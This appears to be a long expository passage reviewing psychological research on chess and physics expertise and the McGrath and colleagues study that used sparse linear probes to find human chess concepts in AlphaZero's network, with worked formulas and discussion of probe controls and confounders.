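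Gobet and Simon (1996), in *Recall of random and distorted chess positions*, tested recall with mirror images of chess positions. Flipping a position left to right keeps every relation of attack and defence but moves almost everything to a less familiar place. A castled king ends up on b1 instead of g1. Flipping it top to bottom and swapping the colours moves the white king to where the black king usually stands and turns it black, so the arrangement is still a common one.

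In one experiment, 25 chess players saw normal and flipped positions for five seconds each. Masters recalled 77% of the pieces when left and right were in their usual places and 63% when they were reversed. For players one class below, the figures were 50% and 39%. Swapping the two ends of the board made no reliable difference. If chunks stored only relations between pieces, none of the flips should have affected recall.

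Masters still recalled far more of a reversed position than of a shuffled one. The simplified version of CHREST stores only exact squares, and reversal lowered its recall by 11 percentage points on average, compared with 10 for the human players. Many of its patterns were common enough to appear in reversed positions too, so the masters' recall doesn't necessarily show that they store relations as well as squares.

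The Finnish psychologist Pertti Saariluoma produced similar evidence by dividing chessboards into quarters. When he swapped two quarters of a position, players remembered the pieces in those quarters even less well than pieces on a random board. When he joined quarters from four different games, each in its proper corner, players recalled the combined position about as well as a real one, although the combined position had no overall plan or history.

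Researchers on the other side of the dispute stress the relations between pieces. McGregor and Howes argued in 2002 that attack and defence are central to skilled players' memory for positions. Alexandre Linhares and Paulo Brum found that stronger players were better at grouping positions by abstract similarity, even when the boards looked different. Merim Bilalić and Fernand Gobet replied that the players had grouped the positions that way because the instructions told them to. Linhares and Brum answered that novices couldn't group them that way even with the instructions.

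This exchange shows that strong players can use abstract relations when a task calls for them, but not that they do so in the first seconds of looking at a board, the period the recall experiments measure.

Gong, Ericsson and Moxley (2015), in *Recall of Briefly Presented Chess Positions and Its Relation to Chess Skill*, compared 25 rated players with 25 people who could not say how a knight or a pawn moves. They also used a new method to identify chunks. Each person saw and rebuilt the same position several times, and a group of pieces counted as a chunk if the person placed them consecutively on both the first and second attempts. This method does not depend on pauses between placements, which can mislead when a player is slow.

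The largest chunk from a real position averaged 4.6 pieces for the players and 2.6 for the non-players. But when Gong and colleagues counted all the relations between neighbouring pieces in a chunk, the two groups hardly differed (2.81 against 2.66 per pair). People who know nothing about chess also group pieces by colour, type and closeness. A cluster of related pieces therefore isn't by itself a sign of chess knowledge, which weakens one of Chase and Simon's arguments. In their own experiment, the master's pattern of relations was also almost the same as the beginner's.

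The groups did differ in attack and defence relations, with 0.47 per pair in players' chunks and 0.23 in non-players'. Learning chess seems to bring these relations into memory, but Gong and colleagues found no reliable increase with rating among the rated players, and so no evidence that stronger players relied on them more. The strongest player in the sample was just below master level, so the results don't show whether masters do. The size of a player's largest chunk was the best predictor of rating, but it explained only about 22% of the differences, so most of the gap between strong and weak players was due to other factors.

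The two sides may be describing different stages of the same process. Gobet and Simon accept that many location-specific patterns could lead a player to the same general idea, such as attacking the king. If so, the expert has a large number of these patterns, which bring to mind a smaller number of concepts.

### Specialists in different openings

If expertise rested mainly on general principles, it should carry over easily from one kind of position to another. Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet tested this in *Specialization effect and its influence on memory and problem solving* (2009). They asked expert players of similar overall strength who specialised in different openings to recall positions and solve problems from inside and outside their own openings.

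Players did better on both the recall and problem-solving tasks within their speciality, performing about as well as players one standard deviation, or roughly 200 Elo points, stronger in general skill. Chassy and Gobet write that a grandmaster in unfamiliar openings would play only like a master. The problem-solving result matters more here than the recall result because it shows that familiarity affects how well experts find moves, not just how much they remember.

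Some of what specialists know is too narrow to count as a concept. Chassy and Gobet compared 76,562 games from 2008 with a database of known openings to see how long players kept to recorded moves. They estimated that a master has memorised about 100,000 opening moves, each useful in only one position. Such knowledge could explain part of the specialists' advantage, alongside chunks and templates that apply to many games.

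Even so, the specialists remained expert players outside their own openings, so much of their skill carried over. A network that plays worse when the pieces start on unusual squares, as some do in Chess960, may therefore still resemble a human expert. Judging this requires comparing its drop in performance with that of human players in the same positions.

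## Experiments on how experts choose moves and explain them

De Groot's memory tests grew out of a larger study, which *Thought and Choice in Chess* (1978) describes. Each player saw an unfamiliar position from a real game and had to find a move as if in a tournament, saying their plans and calculations aloud. The sessions ran from 1938 to 1943, and the players included the world champions Alexander Alekhine and Max Euwe.

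For one position, de Groot compared five grandmasters with five candidate masters, the class just below master:

| Average per player | Grandmasters | Candidate masters |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes taken | 9.6 | 12.8 |
| First moves considered | 4.2 | 3.4 |
| Longest line, counting each side's moves | 6.8 | 6.6 |
| All moves mentioned | 35.0 | 30.8 |
| Quality of the chosen move | 8.2 | 5.2 |

The grandmasters and candidate masters searched about equally deeply and widely, but four of the grandmasters chose moves that would almost certainly have won, and none of the five candidate masters did. De Groot concluded that experience lets a grandmaster see at once what a position is about, so that the search starts with the right moves. In AlphaZero's terms, the grandmasters had a better policy. The memory tests gave some support for De Groot's conclusion. After seeing one 22-piece position for five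 seconds, Euwe rebuilt it perfectly and mentioned the only winning move.

### Pattern recognition against search

Herbert Simon, and later Fernand Gobet, built on this result. They argued that familiar chunks bring promising moves to mind, so a master needs to examine only a few moves and typically fewer than a hundred positions in all. Dennis Holding gave more weight to search, to evaluating the positions it reaches, and to knowledge that players can put into words.

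Holding also objected that de Groot compared grandmasters with players who were already very good, which could hide differences in search. Küchelmann, Velentzas and colleagues (2022), in *Expertise-dependent perceptual performance in chess tasks with varying complexity*, note further criticisms of the small sample and the statistics. According to Chassy and Gobet, later studies that included weaker players consistently found that stronger players search more, although some grandmasters and international masters searched much less than masters. Guillermo Campitelli and Gobet suspected that the difficulty of the positions explained the conflicting results. When they used very complex positions, stronger players searched deeper and considered more positions, sometimes ten times as many as in earlier studies.

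Fast chess is another test, because recognising a pattern takes about a second, while working through variations can take minutes. In 1996 Gobet and Simon pointed to exhibitions in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played about half a dozen strong opponents at once. He had far less time per move than in a tournament but performed only slightly below his usual level. But in 2003 Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst found that grandmasters make more serious mistakes in rapid games than in slow ones, so calculation must matter even to them.

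Both results fit Campitelli and Gobet's explanation that experts rely mostly on recognition when a position is simple or time is short, and search extensively when it is complex and they have time to think.

### Inferring how far people look ahead

Think-aloud transcripts show how far players search ahead only if the players mention everything they consider. In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) instead estimated search depth from players' moves. Their participants played a variant of noughts and crosses on a four-by-nine board, where the first player to get four pieces in a row wins.

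Their model of a player works like a simple chess engine. It scores a position *s* by counting five kinds of features: closeness to the centre, two adjacent pieces in a line, two separated pieces in a line, three in a row and four in a row. It then compares the two sides:

*V*(*s*) = Σ *w*ᵢ [*n*ᵢ(*s*, own) − *n*ᵢ(*s*, opponent)] + noise,

where *n*ᵢ is the count for feature *i* and *w*ᵢ is its weight. The model uses these scores to search:

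1. It scores the position after each legal move and discards moves that score too far below the best.
2. It updates the scores of earlier positions, assuming that each side will choose its best move.
3. It follows the line of best moves for both sides to its end and repeats the process from there. After each round, it stops with a fixed probability.

The model also overlooks each feature with a certain probability, to imitate lapses of attention.

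To measure a person's planning depth, van Opheusden and colleagues adjusted the model's ten parameters to best predict that person's moves. They then measured the average length of the line of best moves in the fitted model's search. If someone regularly blocks threats several moves in advance, the fitted model will search for many rounds. Missing an opponent's three in a row is probably an oversight, so it raises the estimate of lapses instead.

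The fitted models predicted 41% of people's moves in games not used to fit them. The squares that the models' searches visited also resembled the squares people looked at, with an average correlation of 0.54.

Thirty people then played over five sessions and improved by about 90 Elo points. Based on the model, deeper planning contributed an estimated 36 points and fewer lapses 46, while the weights got slightly worse. Planning also deepened among 1,000 users of a mobile app over their first 100 games. Their weights improved too, but had started out worse than those of the thirty players.

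In another experiment, players had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned deeper when they had more time, but did not play reliably better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features at 20 seconds, which cancelled the benefit.

The estimated depth of four to six moves is greater than players reported. Van Opheusden and colleagues point out that the later moves in a plan may be vague, and that their model often keeps searching after its choice has settled. A version that stops sooner gives lower estimates, but depth still increases with expertise. The increase is therefore more trustworthy than the number of moves. The participants also had only a few hours' practice at a new game, so they are hardly comparable to chess masters.

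The result is also consistent with a role for pattern recognition in expertise. People who had completed the five sessions were better than newcomers at rebuilding the features that the model uses to score positions. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that recognising these features more easily lets players evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. They expect chess experts to have an additional advantage, because many useful features of chess are not obvious to a beginner.

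*Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* compares this finding with the behaviour of Maia-3, which relies more on its later layers when set to play at a higher rating. The comparison is loose, since relying on later layers does not necessarily mean looking further ahead in the game.

### When a familiar idea hides a better one

Recognition can also send a search in the wrong direction, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. In Abraham Luchins's experiment, people practised one method of measuring out water with jugs, then received a problem that only a simpler method could solve. Of these people, 64% failed, compared with 5% of those who had not practised.

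Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, in *Inflexibility of Experts*, looked for the effect by asking chess players to find the quickest win in a position with two forced checkmates. One was a "smothered mate", a five-move sequence that every good player knows, in which a knight attacks a king trapped by its own pieces. The other took three moves but was less familiar. All the players quickly saw the smothered mate and said they were looking for something shorter. Half of the international masters found the three-move mate, along with 18% of the masters and none of the candidate masters.

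The researchers then moved one black bishop so that the smothered mate no longer worked, and everyone at these three levels found the shorter mate. Among weaker players who saw only this second version, 63% of Class A players and 13% of Class B players found it. The familiar idea had therefore reduced masters to about the level of players 600 Elo points below them. Expertise also gives some protection from the problem it creates, since the strongest players resisted the familiar idea best.

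*The Mechanism of the Einstellung (Set) Effect* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2010) describes an experiment that tracked the eyes of another group of candidate masters to find out why the players missed the shorter mate. The two mates begin with the same move, so the researchers compared only squares that mattered to one mate and not the other. These players said they were looking for alternatives, but they kept looking back at the squares of the smothered mate and spent little time on those of the shorter one.

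Sheridan and Reingold (2013), in *The Mechanisms and Boundary Conditions of the Einstellung Effect in Chess*, tested 17 experts and 17 unrated club players. Each of the four problems had a tempting, familiar-looking move in one corner of the board and a better move elsewhere. The experts first looked at the corner with the tempting move after an average of 407 milliseconds, and the club players after 719. Both groups spent slightly over 60% of their time looking there.

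In one problem, the familiar move was good but not the best, and eight of the 17 players in each group chose it. The experts who found the best move gradually looked away from the corner, while those who chose the familiar one did not. In the other three problems, the familiar move was a blunder. None of the experts played it, and most of the club players avoided it too. Experts therefore check familiar moves, but they are more likely to stop searching when the move works than when it fails.

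The bishop experiment is also a rare case where a small change shows which pattern determined experts' choices. The candidate masters could find the shorter mate, so a test of whether they knew its pattern would not have revealed that they would fail to use it.

### How physicists sort problems

Experts and beginners may also disagree about which problems are alike. In *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices*, Chi, Feltovich and Glaser (1981) gave 24 textbook mechanics problems to eight advanced doctoral students and eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course. Both groups had to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without working out the answers.

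Both the undergraduates and the doctoral students made about eight or nine categories, but they grouped the problems differently. All eight undergraduates grouped together two problems about rotating disks, and seven grouped together two about blocks on slopes. The doctoral students grouped problems that looked nothing alike but depended on the same law, such as conservation of energy or Newton's second law. They spent 45 seconds per problem, compared with the undergraduates' 30, so they weren't simply doing the same sorting faster.

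Physics problems about similar objects often involve similar laws, so Chi and colleagues wrote 20 new problems that varied the objects and laws separately. Two were identical except for the question at the end. A student who had taken one mechanics course sorted the new problems by their objects and wording, and labelled two of them "conservation of energy" because they mentioned energy, although solving them required conservation of momentum. A physics professor grouped all but one of the problems by the intended law. A fourth-year undergraduate used both laws and objects, dividing problems about forces according to whether they involved springs or other objects.

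Chi and colleagues illustrate the second study with individual sorters, so it is weaker evidence about experts in general than the first. Sorting problems is also a different task from solving them. Mason and Singh repeated the sorting exercise with three large classes in *Assessing expertise in introductory physics using categorization task*, and describe it as one of several indirect signs of expertise.

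### What experts say and what guides their choices

In physics, the concept an expert names is often a law whose equation is part of the solution. Chess advice such as "control the centre" is much less specific. It leaves open how much the centre is worth compared with a pawn or a safer king, so a master who believes it still needs another way to choose a move in most positions.

De Groot called chess thinking "typically non-verbal". Players think about moves, threats and spatial relations, and the game never requires them to give reasons. De Groot gives the example of Baba Sy, a Senegalese grandmaster of draughts who could not read or write.

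An accident in the memory tests gives an idea of what such thinking contains. De Groot, who was also a subject, remembered what the pieces could do better than which pieces were on the board. The experimenter had put a black pawn where a bishop should have been, and de Groot saw the position for seven seconds. He was convinced that Black must have another bishop and tried to work out where it was. It couldn't be on e7, because Black's queen could move there, and it probably wasn't on f8, because Black could castle.

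Players who score higher on tests of verbal chess knowledge tend to be stronger. Chassy and Gobet cite one such test that accounted for 48% of the differences in skill among its participants, only three of whom were masters or better. A shorter test, with 15 multiple-choice questions, accounted for 30%. But strong players may have read more chess books, so these results don't show that strong players use this knowledge to choose moves. Chassy and Gobet also hold that players cannot consciously inspect their chunks and templates.

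In the 1980s, the psychologists Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended think-aloud studies by distinguishing voicing thoughts from explaining them. They argued that people who only voice their thoughts may work more slowly, but otherwise think much as they would in silence. Asking people to explain their thinking can change it, and their explanations may include guesses about causes they never observed. On this view, de Groot's transcripts are good evidence of which moves the players consciously considered, but not of why those moves occurred to them.

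The Einstellung results fit this distinction. The candidate masters who said they were looking for a shorter mate were probably describing their aim correctly, but they did not notice that the familiar mate still influenced what they paid attention to.

Researchers can test more directly whether people use the concepts they say they use by fitting models to their choices. Closeness to the centre is one of the features in van Opheusden and colleagues' model, so a researcher could estimate how much weight a player gives it and compare that with how important the player says it is. This is harder in chess, where researchers have struggled to predict individual players' moves. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest looking for candidate features inside neural networks trained to play the game or to predict human choices. These networks might then help identify concepts that human experts use but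 cannot name.

### What a network could share with an expert

A network could share a master's stored patterns, way of searching or spoken concepts without sharing the other two. Each calls for different evidence:

| Shared with experts | What would count as evidence |
|---|---|
| Stored patterns | The network treats the same positions as similar, and the same familiar patterns mislead it |
| Search | The program examines similar lines of play, and drops or pursues them for similar reasons |
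| Spoken concepts | The network both encodes and uses the concepts that experts name |

AlphaZero searches far more positions than a person does, whatever patterns guide its search. A network that closely followed the advice in chess books might match what masters say better than it matches how they choose their moves.

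## Probing AlphaZero for human chess concepts

Concepts that chess masters can put into words are the easiest to look for in a network, because programmers have already turned many of them into formulas. McGrath and colleagues used such formulas to find out which human concepts AlphaZero's network encodes, in which layers, and at what stage of its training. They released the study in 2021 and a revised version in 2022. Vladimir Kramnik, world chess champion from 2000 to 2007, is a co-author.

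### The concepts and the positions

Ninety-three of the concepts were scores that Stockfish 8 computes for a position, such as material, mobility, king safety, threats, pawn structure and the total. The king safety score, for example, depends on the number and type of enemy pieces attacking the squares around the king, and on how well pawns shelter the king. The "imbalance" score compares the two sides' combinations of pieces and rates a pair of bishops above a bishop and a knight. McGrath and colleagues focused on the difference between the two sides' scores.

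The study used an old version of Stockfish because the chess writers Matthew Sadler and Natasha Regan had already compared its play with AlphaZero's in detail. The researchers wrote another 116 concepts themselves. Many are yes-or-no questions, such as whether the player to move is in check or can capture the enemy queen. Others are counts, such as the number of isolated pawns (pawns with no friendly pawn on either neighbouring file).

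The positions came from 100,000 human games in the ChessBase archive. After removing duplicates, McGrath and colleagues drew 100,000 positions for training each probe, 30,000 for tuning it and 30,000 for testing it. For yes-or-no concepts they balanced the two answers, which left as few as 50,363 training positions for the rarest concept. They probed every stage of AlphaZero's training with the same positions, so any change in a probe's score had to come from a change in the network.

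### How a sparse linear probe works

For a concept *c* and a layer with activations **z**, the probe is

*g*(**z**) = **w** · **z** + *b*.

It multiplies each of the layer's 16,384 activations by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant *b*. For a yes-or-no concept, the function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*⁻ˣ) then turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. Training a probe leaves AlphaZero itself unchanged. It only looks for the weights that minimise

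(1/*N*) Σ (*g*(**z**ₙ) − *c*ₙ)² + λ Σ |*w*ᵢ| + λ|*b*|,

where *c*ₙ is the concept's true value in position *n*. The first term is the average squared error. The others are a penalty on the size of the weights, which pushes most of them to exactly zero and makes the probe "sparse". With λ = 0.01, for instance, giving one more activation a weight of 0.5 adds 0.005 to the penalty, so training does this only if the average squared error falls by more than 0.005. Without a penalty, a probe with 16,384 weights could fit accidents of its training positions.

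The score for a numerical concept is

*r*² = 1 − Σ (*c*ₙ − *g*(**z**ₙ))² / Σ (*c*ₙ − *c̄*)²,

where *c̄* is the concept's average over the test positions. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that always guesses the average scores 0. Suppose a probe uses just two activations, with weights of 2 and −1, to predict how many pawns' worth of material the player to move is ahead:

| Test position | Activation 1 | Activation 2 | Prediction | True value |
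|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 3 | −3 | −3 |

The squared errors add up to 2. The true values average 0, so always guessing 0 would give squared errors totaling 9 + 1 + 1 + 9 = 20. The score is 1 − 2/20 = 0.9. For yes-or-no concepts, McGrath and colleagues rescaled accuracy so that coin-flipping scores 0, and a probe that is right 90% of the time scores 0.8.

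McGrath et al. trained a separate probe for each concept at each layer and at many points in AlphaZero's training. They plotted each concept's scores in a "what-when-where plot", with network depth on one axis and training time on the other.

### What the controls rule out

A probe could score high for reasons unrelated to what AlphaZero learned. The concept might be easy to read from the network's raw input, so McGrath and colleagues trained probes on that input. An untrained network also combines its inputs in thousands of ways, some of which could match a concept by chance, so they trained probes on the network before its first training step too. Both scores were low for most concepts. They also trained probes to predict random numbers instead of a concept, and the score was zero everywhere.

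This last control is weaker than it looks, because each position got its own random number and the test positions were all new. Even a probe that had memorised the whole training set could not have predicted their numbers. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) set a harder test for probes that label words as nouns, verbs and so on. It gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so a probe could succeed by memorising words. A linear probe got 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A slightly more complex probe, a small neural network, got 97.3% and 92.8%, so its success on the real labels was weak evidence about the network under study. This supports McGrath and colleagues' choice of a simple probe. However, chess positions rarely repeat as words do, and *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov,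 2021) notes that it is less clear how to build such a control for anything larger than a word.

A layer can score higher than the raw input even though it cannot add information. Information theorists call this limit the data processing inequality. If *I* measures how much one quantity reveals about another, then

*I*(*c*; **z**⁰) ≥ *I*(*c*; **z**¹) ≥ *I*(*c*; **z**²) ≥ …,

where **z**⁰ is the input and **z**¹, **z**² and so on are the successive layers. But this measure takes no account of how hard the information is to extract. An encrypted message contains its sender's plans in full, and is useless to anyone who can't decrypt it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) replaces the ordinary measure with one that depends on what the observer is able to compute. For an observer limited to weighted sums, the usable information is proportional to the best possible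 *r*², and a layer can increase it.

Suppose a probe is used to detect whether White's rook on d1 can capture a queen on d8. The input represents the rook, the queen and any pieces between them with separate numbers. A weighted sum can add something for each piece, but it cannot require the rook and queen to both be there with nothing between them. If a layer computes an activation that is positive only when these conditions hold, a probe on that layer needs only one weight.

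The penalty on probe weights complicates the comparison for some concepts. Material difference is a weighted sum of the input, so a probe without a penalty could read it perfectly before the network computed anything. McGrath and colleagues' probes could not read it from the input. They could read it only after training, and did so better in later layers. A perfect probe on the input needs a weight for each kind of piece on each square (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook and so on), and these add up to about 2,650 for the two sides. Even with λ at 0.003, the lowest value in the study, the penalty adds about 8 to the loss, as much as predictions that are typically off by almost three pawns. In this case, the network therefore gathered a count that was spread over hundreds of inputs into a few activations, rather than discovering how to count material. This suggests that the count is useful to it.

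### When and where the concepts appear

From 64,000 training steps onward, probes placed after ten layers of the network predicted Stockfish's total score with an *r*² above 0.75. At an *r*² of 0.75, the typical error is half that of always guessing the average. The *r*² was very low early in training, started to climb after 16,000 steps and levelled off at about 128,000 of the million steps.

Many other concepts followed a similar course. Their scores stayed low until about 32,000 training steps and then rose quickly. In the trained network, the scores increased from layer to layer up to about the tenth, then stayed level. McGrath and colleagues infer that the network finishes computing these concepts halfway through its layers, and that the later layers either select moves or compute something not on their list. A second training run, from different random parameters, gave much the same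 plots. One exception, as *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* points out, is the bishop pair, which is clearest very late in training, in the middle to late layers.

The scores for check and for capturing the queen rise over the first several layers, as expected, since each layer combines only nearby squares. The score for mate threat, which is whether the opponent could give checkmate if it were their turn, rises throughout the network. To encode mate threat, the network must in effect look one move ahead for the opponent, without help from the search.

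Some concepts scored badly everywhere, and a disproportionate number of these involve pawns. One is the number of pawns that make a player's only bishop a "bad bishop". There are more pawns on the board than any other type of piece, so a probe needs more weights to count them, and the penalty on weights affects pawn concepts more. A low score may therefore only mean that the network spreads the information over many activations, not that AlphaZero does without the concept.

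McGrath and colleagues describe the same problem for any concept tied to a place on the board. If each of 64 activations, one per square, becomes positive when the queen on that square is in danger, the network encodes the threat perfectly. But a sparse probe might give weight only to the squares where queens are most often in danger, and miss threats on the others.

In well-trained networks, probe accuracy for three of Stockfish's scores (threats, material and imbalance) peaks in an early layer and then falls sharply. The network may use these quantities in intermediate steps and then discard them, or it may store them in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Or AlphaZero may come to judge threats and material differently from Stockfish. Plots over training time give some support to this last explanation, because the match with Stockfish's threats score improved as AlphaZero got stronger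 and then got worse. Sadler and Regan's comparison of the two programs' games had also suggested that the programs value unequal exchanges of pieces differently. The simple count of material, which unlike Stockfish's material score doesn't change with the phase of the game, can still be recovered from the later layers. If concepts diverge as play improves, the divergence should appear first in concepts like threats, which require a judgement about how much each threat matters.

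AlphaZero isn't public, so outsiders can't repeat the study. Hammersborg and Strümke (2023), in *Information based explanation methods for deep learning agents*, applied the same method to networks from Leela Chess Zero that share AlphaZero's design and training method. They tested eight concepts at twelve points in training and judged the resulting plots strikingly similar to AlphaZero's. The networks first came to encode whether the player was in check, and soon afterwards threats to either queen. The similarity makes it unlikely that the results depend on an accident of DeepMind's training runs, but it is little evidence about whether a different kind of learner would encode the same concepts.

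### Where the probe and Stockfish disagree

A probe's mistakes can reveal what information it uses. McGrath and colleagues looked at the 0.05% of test positions (about 15 of 30,000) where the probe for Stockfish's total score was furthest off. In 12 of them, the probe rated White's position higher than Stockfish did. In all 12, White could take Black's queen, typically halfway through an exchange of queens.

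When Black has just taken White's queen in such an exchange and White is about to recapture, a count of the pieces puts White nine points behind, though the sides will be level after the next move. Stockfish's evaluation formula can ignore this because Stockfish searches through exchanges before applying the formula. AlphaZero's search can stop in the middle of an exchange, so its network has to anticipate the recapture. McGrath and colleagues tried this combination of concept, layer and training step first, so they did not pick it for its neat result.

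The outliers are good evidence that the network looks slightly ahead, but they also cast doubt on what the probe found. The probe was trained only to match Stockfish's evaluation, yet where that evaluation differed from the likely result of the game, the probe's output was closer to the likely result. The probe may well have been reading AlphaZero's own estimate of who is winning. The network must compute that estimate anyway, and it will correlate with any sensible evaluation of a position, including one written by programmers. A high probe score for Stockfish's total evaluation is therefore less surprising than a high score for one of its components would be.

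### Predicting AlphaZero's evaluation from human concepts

Probes show that a concept is readable, but not how it relates to the network's outputs. McGrath and colleagues approached this by working in the other direction. They took the concepts' values as inputs and fitted a formula to predict AlphaZero's value *v*:

*v̂* = tanh(*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *b*).

The tanh function squeezes the sum into the range from −1 to 1, the same range as AlphaZero's value output. The researchers refitted the formula at each stage of training to see how the weights changed.

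In one version, the only inputs were the differences in the numbers of pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens. By 128,000 training steps, the weights, measured in pawns, were close to the conventional piece values. In another version, the inputs were six of Stockfish's scores, which McGrath and colleagues rescaled to make the weights comparable. According to the revised analysis, which covers three training runs, the weights for material and space (how many safe squares a side has behind its central pawns) were reliably different from zero after 2,000 steps. The weights for king safety, threats and mobility were reliably different from zero only after 8,000 steps, and these scores did not matter much until 32,000. The weight for imbalance stayed tiny throughout. Probes also began to find many of the concepts inside the network at roughly 32,000 steps.

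AlphaZero learns about material before king safety, as chess beginners do. Almost any learner that starts from nothing would probably do the same, because material is the simplest of these concepts and the best single guide to who will win.

The formula also describes only how AlphaZero's evaluations vary with features of the position, without using the network's activations, so it doesn't show how the network produces those evaluations. Endgame databases, for example, store the result of every position with only a few pieces, which programmers compute by working backwards from checkmate. A formula fitted to those results would also give a queen a higher value than a rook, although the database contains no concept of material. The conventional piece values are roughly right, so the evaluations of any good system should be consistent with them.

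### AlphaZero's openings and human history

If the game itself determines the order in which players discover ideas, AlphaZero's training should resemble the history of human chess. McGrath and colleagues compared the opening moves in each.

The variety of first moves can be measured by entropy, −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, where *p* is the share of games (or the policy's probability) for each move. An untrained AlphaZero gives all 20 legal first moves about the same probability, for an entropy of 4.32 bits. After a million training steps, the entropy averaged 2.86 bits, about the same as an even choice among seven moves. Human play became more varied over time. In recorded games before 1800, players almost always opened by moving the pawn in front of the king two squares, and the entropy was 0.33 bits. By the end of the twentieth century, it had reached 1.87 bits in top-level play, equivalent to an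 even choice among three to four moves.

Part of this contrast arises because AlphaZero's records include its games as a beginner, while nobody recorded the games of the first people to play chess at random. AlphaZero's training also adds noise to encourage exploration, which gives every move some probability.

The programs also differed from each other. In the Ruy Lopez, one of the oldest openings, White attacks a knight with a bishop on the third move. Black's traditional reply is to challenge the bishop with a pawn (a6). The alternative is the Berlin defence, which brings out the other knight (Nf6). Players long considered the Berlin slightly worse, until Kramnik championed it at the top level. Four training runs of AlphaZero gave these probabilities:

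| Black's reply | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berlin defence (Nf6) | 5.5% | 92.8% | 88.9% | 7.7% |
| Traditional reply (a6) | 89.2% | 2.0% | 4.6% | 85.8% |

Grandmasters now consider the two moves about equally good, yet each run settled firmly on one of them. When the game doesn't favour one choice, even identical learners can end up with different ones. This is a slight reason to doubt that everything AlphaZero has in common with human players was inevitable. However, two networks could prefer different moves while encoding the same concepts.

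AlphaZero learned the standard openings quickly. At the start of training, it gave the four most popular human replies to the king's pawn opening a combined probability of 20%, as expected from choosing at random among the twenty legal replies. Between 25,000 and 60,000 training steps, their combined probability rose to 80%. McGrath and colleagues suggest that the network could recognise good openings only after it had learned about material and mobility.

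### Kramnik's commentary

Kramnik compared successive versions of AlphaZero by studying 100 games from each of three matches, before seeing the other results. He found that the version trained for 16,000 steps evaluated material only crudely and lost pieces in complicated exchanges. It lost all 100 games to the 32,000-step version. That version underestimated attacks on its king, overestimated its own attacks, and won only one game against the 64,000-step version. The 128,000-step version was better still at judging which attacks would succeed. It sometimes won by accepting a sacrifice and surviving the attack that followed.

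Kramnik also thought that AlphaZero learned tactics (short sequences that win material or give checkmate) before positional play, which pursues slower advantages. To test this, McGrath and colleagues had versions of AlphaZero from different points in training play 1,000 games from ten tactical openings and 1,000 from ten positional ones. Between 32,000 and 64,000 training steps, AlphaZero improved by about 365 Elo points in the tactical openings and 343 in the positional ones. Between 64,000 and 128,000 steps, it improved by about 152 and 123 points. The gains were larger in the tactical openings, as Kramnik expected, but the differences are small, and the researchers call the evidence circumstantial.

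Kramnik reached his account independently, and it matches the fitted formulas, in which material also came before king safety. But a grandmaster will describe a program's improvement in the terms grandmasters use. His commentary therefore shows that human concepts are good for describing how AlphaZero's play changed, but it can't show that the network itself uses them.

### Confounders and unused information

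McGrath and colleagues acknowledge that a probe may pick up a confounder, something correlated with the concept it is meant to detect. In human games, for instance, the player with the safer king is often winning for other reasons. Part of a king-safety probe's score could therefore come from the network's estimate of the result. Testing the probe on new positions would not reveal this, because king safety and the expected result are correlated there too.

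Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, measured how accurate a probe can be when it learns only from confounders, using a network that classifies photographs. For example, they trained an ordinary probe to detect horses and collected pictures without horses that it wrongly classified as containing them. They then trained a second probe to detect those pictures. It could pick out real horses fairly well, although it had never been trained on an example of one. Over 148 kinds of object, these second probes were right 74% of the time, compared with 81% for ordinary probes and 50% for guessing. Their probes were trained on only 100 pictures each and had no sparsity penalty, so chess probes trained on tens of thousands of positions should be less prone to accidental correlations, but more data would not remove a correlation that really exists in human games.

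One way to separate a concept from its companions is to train a probe on one kind of position and test it on another. Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out when this should succeed. In their example, a probe learns to tell squares from circles using only red shapes, and then has to classify blue ones. Let α be the cosine of the angle between the direction that separates red squares from red circles in the network's activations and the direction that separates the blue ones. The share of blue shapes that the probe gets wrong is then approximately

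Φ(−α*d* / 2σ),

where *d* is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, σ is the spread of the blue shapes along the probe's direction, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the directions are the same, α is 1 and the error is as low as it can be. If they are at right angles, α is 0 and the probe is guessing. In chess, a probe could learn king safety from positions with queens on the board and face positions without them. McGrath and colleagues drew their training and test positions from the same mixture of human games, so their scores don't show whether the network has one concept of king safety or several that apply in different circumstances.

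A probe can find a concept in a network even if the network doesn't use it. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In some of the training sets, every sentence was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. Probes could read tense from these networks about as well as from networks trained on mixed sentences, with accuracies of 82.8% and 82.9% for one design. Much of the information came from word representations learned in earlier training. AlphaZero had no earlier training, so the evidence that it uses the concepts probes find is stronger. But Ravichander and colleagues found that networks without earlier training can also retain properties that don't help with their task, though probes read them less accurately. *ICON decomposition* (2026) still describes the gap between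 what probes can read and what the network uses as the central problem with linear probes.

McGrath and colleagues considered altering AlphaZero's activations directly to test whether it uses a concept. They decided against it because the changes might push the network into states that never occur in play, where its behaviour would mean little. Later researchers have tried such interventions on other chess networks.

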